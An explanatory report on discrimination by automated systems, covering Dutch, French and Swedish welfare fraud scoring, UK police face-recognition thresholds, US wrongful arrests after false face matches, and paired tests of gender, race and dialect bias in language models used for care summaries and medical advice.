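When the model selected an application, the office withheld payment until a staff member had dealt with the case, and usually asked for documents. Between 2014 and 2019 this happened to about 79,000 people who claimed childcare or rent benefit. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. Staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. This made the system a black box as Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) uses the term, meaning a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but do not know how it works.

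This became a national scandal because the rules ruined families, not because payments were delayed, though a delay can be serious for a poor family. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that staff could stop the benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or if parents had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. A family that had received €10,000 and still owed its nursery €200 could therefore face a demand for far more than €200. The office wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, and some had to repay thousands of euros.

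Officials also used nationality outside the model. From 2013 the office searched its records for unusual numbers of applications from particular nationalities. In two fraud investigations it requested the details of all applicants of a certain nationality. The authority also found this unlawful and discriminatory. These investigations mostly began with a suspicious childcare organisation, so a family could be scrutinised because of the nursery it used.

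With a fair model, the same rules would have spread the damage more evenly over the population. If the rules had been reasonable, the biased model would still have discriminated against foreign families by causing them more delays and paperwork, but few of them would have lost their savings. The effects of the model and the rules cannot be fully separated, however. The junior minister admitted in 2022 that staff had added the model's scores to assessments in fraud investigations, contrary to what parliament had heard four months earlier. She could not rule out that the people the model over-selected had also suffered disproportionately in those investigations.

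Parliament's inquiry looked mainly at the rules and institutions. Its report, *Ongekend Onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the benefits office, the lawmakers who wrote such a harsh law and the judges who upheld it. The government resigned the following month. College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, points out that an advisory committee had already used the term "institutional bias". In July 2020, the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2020), had published a letter in which the government apologised for the use of nationality. In 2021, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and related violations.

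The benefits office had built the model and chosen its indicators. Its staff needed no statistics or knowledge of hidden inequalities to foresee the problem, because the scorecard had a line for nationality. Anyone who read it could have objected, and an employee with a foreign passport might have been quicker to do so. But the main problem seems to have been the office's unwillingness to listen to warnings rather than a lack of them. In April 2017 someone reported to the authority that the office might be using nationality to decide whom to check. The tax administration denied this in July, and the office's director did not concede until April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The office completed a data protection assessment of the model in March 2021, eight months after it stopped using the model.

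### France's family benefits agency

The model now in use at France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, contains neither nationality nor sex, which are easy to remove from a scorecard. Every month the agency calculates more than 13 million risk scores from data on over 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group is one of 25 organisations asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring.

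The best figures come from an October 2025 study by the agency's own statisticians of the households it had checked in 2024 because of a high score under its 2018 model. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' brief of December 2025, quotes the percentages in the first two columns below. The last column is calculated from them. For single parents, it is (49 ÷ 16) ÷ (51 ÷ 84), or about 5.

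| Household | Share of all households | Share of score-driven checks | Chance of such a check, relative to other households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives minimum income benefit | 13% | 51% | 7.0 times |
| Single parent | 16% | 49% | 5.0 times |
| One adult, not French | 8% | 23% | 3.4 times |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 22% | 2.5 times |
| Receives allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.9% | 2.0 times |

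More than nine in ten of the single parents were women, so the scores led to far more checks on mothers than on fathers.

Much of this probably happens because the model targets households that the agency has overpaid by more than €600 in six months. In April 2025 the basic minimum income benefit for one person was €646.52 a month, so a single month's mistake could put a claimant over that threshold. A household whose only benefit is €100 a month could not exceed it even if every payment was a mistake. Even perfect predictions of large overpayments would therefore lead inspectors to people who depend heavily on benefits, and the rules for those benefits are also the most complicated.

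The agency could also have looked for underpayments, so that some checks would have ended with claimants receiving money they were owed. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments, but only 40% of overpayments. This is a sensible reason if the purpose is to correct the accounts, but it doesn't make the checks less intrusive for claimants who have to let an inspector into their homes.

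Single parents do receive more than their share of overpayments. In November, a working group of the ethics committee heard that they accounted for 27% of large, long-lasting overpayments but 49% of the highest 1% of scores (Cnaf, 2025). The model may exaggerate their risk, but accurate scores can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 100 single parents each have a 30% chance of an overpayment and 400 other households each have a 20% chance. The single parents will account for 30 of the 110 expected overpayments, or 27%. If the agency can make only 100 checks and starts with the highest risks, it will check all 100 single parents. About 70 of those checks will find no overpayment. The false positive rate will be 100% for single parents and zero for other households.

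A small difference in average risk can thus become a very large difference in treatment, because the agency ranks people and checks only those at the top. To find out whether Cnaf's scores also exaggerate the risk, one would need to know how often checks on each type of household found an overpayment. Checking some households at random would reduce the difference in treatment, but it would also find fewer errors per check. The working group knew of this alternative and thought a debate about it would be hard to avoid.

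France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, gave the court an opinion in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion confirmed serious discrimination. The passages in the group's own brief are more cautious. They state that Cnaf had not shown that the extra checks were necessary and appropriate, or that there was no indirect discrimination. This matters because, under French law, claimants need only present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then justify them. Cnaf disputes that this rule applies here. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed yet.

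Cnaf replied in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The agency introduced a new model in January 2026 and published the source code. The model leaves out nationality, sex, address and place of residence, and inspectors make the final decision to check someone. The agency says it cannot avoid using people's economic situation, and that scores account for less than 1% of its checks. But most of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of records. Scores led to 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out on documents or in person, or roughly 160,000.

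The agency had already left out sex and nationality when it built the 2018 model, which produced the figures in the table. The new model keeps several features that can reveal what kind of household someone has. It considers whether the household includes a partner without work or a child over 19, and whether a legal guardian manages the file, which can indicate a disability. For periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations, it also considers maintenance payments, which often indicate separated parents. Some of these features may be good predictors of error. According to the claimants, the agency's own study found that nearly all the disparities would persist in the new version. Amsterdam also removed sensitive features from Smart Check, its model for welfare applications, but abandoned it after a trial showed bias.

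Outsiders cannot easily compare the two French models. The claimants are challenging a decision that Cnaf made while it was using the 2018 version, but the code it published is for the new one. La Quadrature du Net (2026) requested the older code in January and had received no answer when it wrote to the court in February.

The agency itself chose the target and the features, and it had reason to expect trouble. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing recalled a 2012 Cnaf circular that advised local offices to target people born outside the European Union. The agency answered that it no longer applied the circular and that a neutral algorithm now selected the cases. It set up an ethics committee, which includes claimants' representatives and outside experts, only the year before it introduced the new model. By late 2025 the committee was discussing the likelihood of lawsuits.

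### A warning in Sweden

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using machine learning in 2013 to choose which recipients of certain benefits to investigate, including parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 its supervising inspectorate concluded that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment, but the agency rejected the analysis as flawed. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency refused to give journalists the data behind the analysis, so they got it from the inspectorate. Computer Weekly reported that their investigation found the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees, and was poor at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud.

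According to Amnesty International, a former data protection officer of the agency had also warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people. The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency took the system out of use during the inquiry. IMY then closed the case (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*), seven years after the inspectorate's report.

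## Match thresholds and the people who act on the result

The Dutch, French and Swedish agencies used their own models, but police forces usually buy face-matching software from a company. Someone in government or the police then decides how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match, and officers decide what to do about a match. Both decisions can treat groups unequally, and the company's engineers don't make either of them. The best-documented example is the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share and which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody.

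### How a face search works

Suppose a shop's camera records a theft and nobody recognises the thief. An officer sends a still from the recording, known as the probe image, to a specially trained operator. The software scores every photograph in the database for its similarity to the probe image and lists those above the threshold, most similar first. This candidate list may be empty. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If one seems to show the same person, the operator passes the name to the investigating officer, who should look for other evidence.

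With a low threshold, the software will usually find a thief if his photograph is in the database. But if it isn't, the software may list an innocent person who looks like him. A high threshold makes that mistake less likely, but the software can then miss the thief, especially if the image being searched is blurred.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought the database's software from Cognitec. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it had commissioned. Police treat the results as intelligence, not as evidence, and the rules require them to corroborate a result before acting on it.

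### The test published in December 2025

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches the gallery included another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The laboratory used the second set to measure the false positive identification rate:

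false positive identification rate = searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

This rate counts searches, so a search that returns one wrong candidate counts the same as a search that returns fifty. The groups in the table refer to the people in the probe images. The person at risk is the stranger the software lists, but most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. All figures are percentages, and the last row gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the gallery.

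| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Right person found | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |

The software made no false matches for anyone at a match threshold of 0.90, but at 0.80 it made them in about one in ten searches for Black women and almost never in searches for White people. The same software could therefore look harmless or badly biased depending on the threshold, which its user can change.

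The Home Office has not published the match threshold that police use. According to its summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, but "in a limited set of circumstances" it is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups. Only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached 99% in the test, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range, where the differences between groups were large. The statement about limited circumstances is true but may understate the problem.

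The exact ratios are less reliable than the pattern. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The laboratory reports a margin of error as large as the White rate of 0.04%, which suggests that this rate comes from a single volunteer. It would therefore be unwise to divide 5.5 by 0.04 and conclude that the software is 137 times worse for Black people.

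The rates also can't be applied to the real database, because the make-up of a gallery affects false matches, as it did in NIST's tests. The real database has about a hundred times as many images as the test gallery and, unlike that gallery, is unbalanced. In the arrest figures the laboratory used for comparison, Black women accounted for 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. A database of that size with those proportions would hold about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery, and over 400 times as many of White men. False matches would rise for both groups, probably by more for White men, and the ratio between the groups could be much smaller than in the test.

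### Why raising the threshold can widen the ratio

A higher threshold reduces false matches for every group, but it can also increase the ratio between the groups' false match rates. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the score of the best wrong match in each search follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. The mean is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, as might happen if the software had learned to tell group B's faces apart less well.

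| Threshold | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Difference | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.35 | 0.04% | 0.94% | 0.90 points | 23 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.13 points | 43 |

In 100,000 searches for each group, raising the threshold from 3.35 to 4 prevents about 800 false matches in group B and about 37 in group A. Group B sees the larger reduction, but its false match rate relative to group A's nearly doubles, because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre and both thresholds are further from group A's centre than from group B's. At a score of t, false matches are e^(t − 0.5) times as common in group B as in group A, a ratio that rises with t.

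Police could equalise the two rates by setting a threshold of 3.35 for group A and 4.35 for group B. The software would then have to sort people by race before searching and apply a different threshold to each group, which could be challenged as direct discrimination. It would also miss more of the people in group B who were in the database.

The National Physical Laboratory found the same effect in its own data. It calculated who the top wrong candidates would be if the people in the probe images had the same demographic mix as the arrest figures. Without a threshold, every search for someone outside the gallery returns a wrong candidate, and 4% of the top candidates would be Black women. With a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of those searches return anyone, but 9% of the top candidates would be Black women. In 1,000 such searches, the threshold would reduce the number of Black women who are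 top candidates from 40 to about 12, although their share would more than double. The number of White men would fall from 470 to about 38.

A campaigner who quotes the ratio and an official who quotes the number of people affected can draw opposite conclusions from the same change. The number matters more to someone who might be visited because of a match, but the ratio is better evidence that the software has a fault.

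### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office had known since at least 2022, from its own tests, that the technology produced more false positives for women than for men and performed unevenly across racial groups. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to reconstruct what followed. The council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias considerably but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

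The strength of the forces' case depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the test allows a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the higher threshold made no false matches and found 92% of the people in the database, as 0.90 did in the laboratory. If 14% of searches produced a match at the higher threshold, about 15% of searches were for someone in the database (0.14 ÷ 0.92). At the old setting, 56% of searches had produced a match, so about 41 of every 56 searches with a result had returned only innocent people.

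That guess is probably too hard on the police. Most of the volunteers' photographs were good, but real probe images often come from security cameras and phones. A poor image lowers the score of a correct match too, so the higher threshold must have discarded some real suspects. The losses in the test were also uneven. At 0.90 the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. Missing a burglar can harm his victims, who may live in the same neighbourhood and belong to the same group as him.

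The police faced a real trade-off and settled it in private. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By that November, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The association of the elected commissioners who oversee the police, the APCC (2025), attributed this more to luck than design. Police can also question someone because of a false match without arresting them, and nobody knows how many people they questioned for that reason.

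### What officers did with the matches

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. The laboratory ran its volunteers' photographs through the software alone, so it did not test how well people do this.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined the checks and reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives the main findings. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match and made too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. They also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

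Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 215,600, returned at least one possible match. If that percentage measures the same thing as the earlier 56%, searches were returning candidates more often than before police chiefs tried to reduce the number. At this volume, the human checks need to be very accurate. If half of the searches with a match returned only innocent people, and the checks caught all but one in a thousand of those errors, police would still pursue about 108 innocent people a year. Both rates are invented for illustration, but neither is especially pessimistic.

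The regulator also found weaknesses when it audited five police forces. It reported that they complied better with data protection rules when they used live cameras than when they searched old footage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be because live cameras have attracted most of the public argument.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

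The Home Office has chosen a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers. On this algorithm's own scale, the highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 and the lowest for a correct one was 3,981. Any threshold between the two produced no errors of either kind for any group.

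The new algorithm also treats groups more evenly when the threshold is too low. At a setting where 2% of all searches for people outside the gallery returned a match, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. With the old software at a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate was 2.7%, with 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, had asked whether the technology was useful only to people who would accept its biases. With good photographs, this algorithm can evidently be useful to people who would not accept them.

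Security-camera images will be harder to match because they lower the scores of correct matches. A gallery of 19 million will also contain closer lookalikes than one of 180,000, so the scores of correct and false matches may well overlap in practice. Police would then face the old choice again. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test allows for this by treating later changes to the settings as a matter of operational policy for the police. The test cannot fully support the ministry's more recent description of the algorithm as "without bias".

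Police are also still waiting for the algorithm. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it operationally early in 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could begin to adopt it in 2027.

The same announcement promised a law that would create a watchdog with the power to ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The law would also require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. Testing alone would not have prevented the events of 2024, since police had the test results and lowered the threshold anyway. A supplier could also truthfully report that the old software makes no false matches at a threshold of 0.90. To be effective, the rules would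 have to cover the threshold as well as the software.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money. According to his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the details should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

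### Wrongful arrests in the United States

When police don't check a match properly, they can arrest the wrong person. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a false match. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that software supplied his name.

Yu and Wessler, two of the organisation's lawyers, list 14 of the cases and report that most of the people were Black. Higher false match rates for Black people could explain this, but so could a larger share of Black people among the people police search for or hold photographs of. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these causes. Some of the others were White. Software with equal error rates for every group would not have protected one of them, Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma who spent six months in jail.

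Someone had used false identities to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private investigators. A member of the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, which made the software's guess look like an identification by a person. The detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought they looked alike. They did not find out whether Williams, who had never been to Maryland, could have been there, and they did not follow up another name on a fraudulent cheque.

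Several of the other arrests would have been easy to avoid. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos, although these features visibly distinguished them from the suspects pictured. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed away from him.

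The ACLU, which represents Robert Dillon in a case now before a court, gives his side in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In August 2024 police arrested Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance pictures through a face recognition program, which returned him as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a lineup, and police used the two results to get a warrant.

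The lawsuit alleges that police left out evidence in Dillon's favour when they asked for the warrant. A worker had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of number-plate cameras had not found his car near the restaurant around that time. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but Dillon had already spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for his release.

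In Dillon's case, the witness identification depended on the software match, so the two were not independent evidence. The software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so when it is wrong, it tends to pick a lookalike. If police put that lookalike among five people whom they chose without the software, a witness will naturally pick the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which this happened. An officer who compares the two pictures by eye repeats the same test. A useful check has to concern something other than the face, such as where the person was that day, how tall he is or whose fingerprints are on the counter.

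Many police departments already warned officers that a match was not enough for an arrest, and officers ignored the warning. Detroit has since adopted a stricter rule as part of its settlement with Robert Williams, another man it wrongfully arrested. Officers there may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. Such a rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon, if the evidence was as he describes. It would help someone like Kimberlee Williams less if the detectives did not know that the lead came from software.

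### What the software's designers could have changed

Cognitec's engineers could have reduced the gap between groups at a given threshold. Idemia's results show that much smaller gaps are possible, although its algorithm is newer. A team with Black women on it might have tested the software on Black women sooner, as the argument from *Gender Shades* suggests. But the police database used a version that Cognitec had released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the company had updated the software several times since then, with improvements that showed up in NIST's tests. By 2025, part of the remedy was for the Home Office to install newer software.

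Designers also influence how people use a product. They could set a high default match threshold and, whenever an operator lowers it, show the expected false matches for each group. They could attach to every result a record of who ran the search and which image they used, and require the operator to enter a reason for accepting a candidate. These features would have helped the inspectors, and possibly the detectives in Maryland, though the bank investigator could still have retyped the name into an email without the record.

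A customer who wants more leads can disregard all of this. The police chiefs did not need a warning on the screen, because they had acknowledged in their own documents that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and gender. They weighed this against the loss of operational effectiveness. A more varied group of chiefs might have weighed the two differently, or asked how many of the lost leads had been correct before giving up the higher threshold, but hiring different engineers at Cognitec would not have changed who made the decision.

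## Language models that answer differently depending on who is described

Chatbots have no equivalent of the match threshold, which police can choose by counting the false matches at each setting. They produce text, and the same model may summarise care records and sort job applications. Bias against a group may be as subtle as a missing adjective. Researchers therefore look for it by giving a model the same task twice and changing only the person described. Most of the evidence comes from these tests, which cannot show that anybody lost a job or a home visit. The two cases at the end of this section occurred in products the public was using, and neither closely resembled what the tests measure.

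### How a chatbot comes to favour or slight a group

A language model is a program that learns which words are likely to come next by training on an enormous amount of text. If nine in ten of the nurses in that text are women, the model may learn to give "she" a probability of 0.9 in a sentence about a nurse. A chatbot that picks words in proportion to these probabilities will then write "she" about nine times in ten, while one that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time.

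Models seem to exaggerate in a similar way when they invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented the racial mix of patients for 89% of the medical conditions tested and o3-mini for 78%, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4. Both newer models made too many patients Black for conditions stereotypically associated with Black people, such as sarcoidosis and lupus.

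Companies train language models further on raters' judgements of their answers. This can remove prejudices that raters recognise but may leave others in place.

The company that runs a chatbot writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives with each user's message. These instructions might set a tone or forbid a subject. The company can change them in minutes without retraining the model, so a chatbot's treatment of a group can change from one day to the next.

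### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers send a model the same prompt twice with one detail changed, such as a name, sex or dialect. This is hard to do with people, because a doctor who has just seen a case will remember it, but a model can judge the same case thousands of times.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that recommends a strong painkiller for a White man but not for a Black woman with identical symptoms might have changed its answer even if the patient's description had stayed the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a medical system changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs with nothing altered. They call this rate the noise floor. If 9% of a model's answers change when the patient's race does, race may explain almost none of those changes.

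The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes should hurt both groups about equally often. If 100 pairs of answers differ, chance is a good explanation for the White patient doing better in 52 of them, but not for his doing better in 70.

If a difference remains after these checks, the changed detail caused it. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that the test still cannot show why the model responded to that detail. For example, a name may suggest social class as well as race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same racial group to a model and found that the measured bias varied in both size and direction.

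### Summaries of care records

Care services in the UK already use language models to write up visits and summarise long case files. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries differ with the gender of the person described. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London council and made a male and a female version of each, identical apart from gendered words such as "Mrs" and "he". Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

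Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were current when he began. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. It called men "disabled" 18 times and women once, and described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. It described one 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history" and poor mobility. When the same person was presented as a woman, it described her as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, it described the man as having been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman for "health complications".

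The men's summaries mentioned more illnesses mostly because Gemma left things out of the women's, not because it made up illnesses for the men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that wasn't in the original.

Gemma's summaries of women were more positive in tone than its summaries of men. Councils give care according to need, so a more positive summary may get someone less care. An automatic check for hostile language could easily have misclassified this difference as a bias in women's favour. A tester would have to know how councils allocate care to see the harm.

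Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer women less, and an assessment in person should correct some of the difference. He also did not show that any council uses either model. The records were short, under 500 words each. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from his results that choosing a model is a clinical decision. That seems right, but it would be a mistake to choose Llama 3 for every purpose on this evidence. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

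### Medical advice for different patients

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest test of medical advice. Researchers gave the patient in each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The models sometimes changed their advice about urgency, tests, treatment or mental health even though the symptoms stayed the same.

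An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about individual models. It used 500 cases, 23 patient groups and a control version that gave no background. The biggest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o recommended a mental health assessment 73% more often for homeless patients than for control patients, and Qwen-2-72B did so 36% more often for bisexual patients. Differences in urgency were much smaller. For example, Llama-3.1-70B gave Black patients an urgency score 2.7% higher than the control. High-income patients were more likely to get a recommendation for advanced scans, and low-income patients were more likely to get no recommendation for further tests.

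With 23 groups, nine models and four questions, there were 828 possible comparisons. Even fair models would produce about 41 "significant" differences by chance at the usual 5% cut-off. Chance is unlikely to explain the main findings, since *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the published results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

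Some of the differences may not have been biased responses. Homeless people have more mental illness than average, so a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about it. The wording of the prompts may also have led the models to treat personal details as relevant. If a note about a sprained ankle mentions that the patient is bisexual, a reader may assume the writer had a reason to include it. Neither explanation accounts well for the differences in scans, because a patient's income has no obvious bearing on whether a CT scan would help.

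Later results on race and sex are more reassuring. Young and Matthews asked 17 models, including some from 2026, about treating pain, because American doctors have long undertreated pain in Black patients. They described each patient as one of four races and either sex, sometimes explicitly and sometimes only through a name. None of their 1,386 main comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed far more from one another. For the same White male patient, one model chose the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. A hospital's choice of model might therefore affect a patient's treatment more than any racial bias in the model.

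These findings are compatible with those of Omar and colleagues, whose largest differences involved homelessness and sexual orientation, neither of which Young and Matthews tested. Their results on opioids are also less precise than those on pain ratings, and in the first part of their study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Some recent tests do show differences by race or sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Diagnostic accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten instances with a basic prompt, and in none when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports much larger effects. ChatGPT-4o shifted its recommendations in 90% of tests on real case reports when the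 demographic labels changed. That study's tasks required relative judgements, which may bring out associations that a model does not show when it assesses one patient at a time.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* audited 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better prognosis than men by about 4% of one step on a five-step scale, a difference no dentist would notice.

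Instructing a model to be fair helps only partly and can also do harm. In the Mount Sinai study, such instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models with an added instruction about equity. In 49% of cases on average, the leading commercial models then gave the patient a race or social situation that nobody had mentioned. Across all 47 models, this changed a correct answer to a wrong one in a small share of cases.

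### Prejudice against a dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) changed only how a person wrote, whereas most testers would think of changing a patient's race or sex. They borrowed the idea from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers.

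Researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Some came in pairs with the same meaning, for example "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and a version beginning "I am so happy". Using prompts that never mentioned race, the researchers then measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts each model predicted for the writer.

When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave "intelligent" and "ambitious" among its strongest associations. For people who wrote in African American English, its strongest associations included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models tested also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When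 the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

Courts do not sentence people based on a tweet, so these percentages do not predict court outcomes. The more important finding concerns training. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human judgements, and scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

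| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large and the second is indistinguishable from chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the people who filter training text and judge answers recognize open racism but are less aware of prejudice about dialect, so the models learned to avoid only open racism. As with transcription software, a team would need someone who knows the dialect. The training text is little help, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

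The 2024 models have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate about 2,000 pairs of tweets for qualities such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard English versions better on almost every quality. The gap generally grew when the researchers gave a model both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This is worrying for anyone who uses a model to rank people by their writing.

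The largest gaps were in ratings for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated. Unusual spelling might explain those ratings, but it does not explain why a model would rate the writer as less intelligent. Kondapally and colleagues also retrained Llama-3.1-8B to try to make it give both versions the same scores. This reduced the gap for some qualities and increased it for others.

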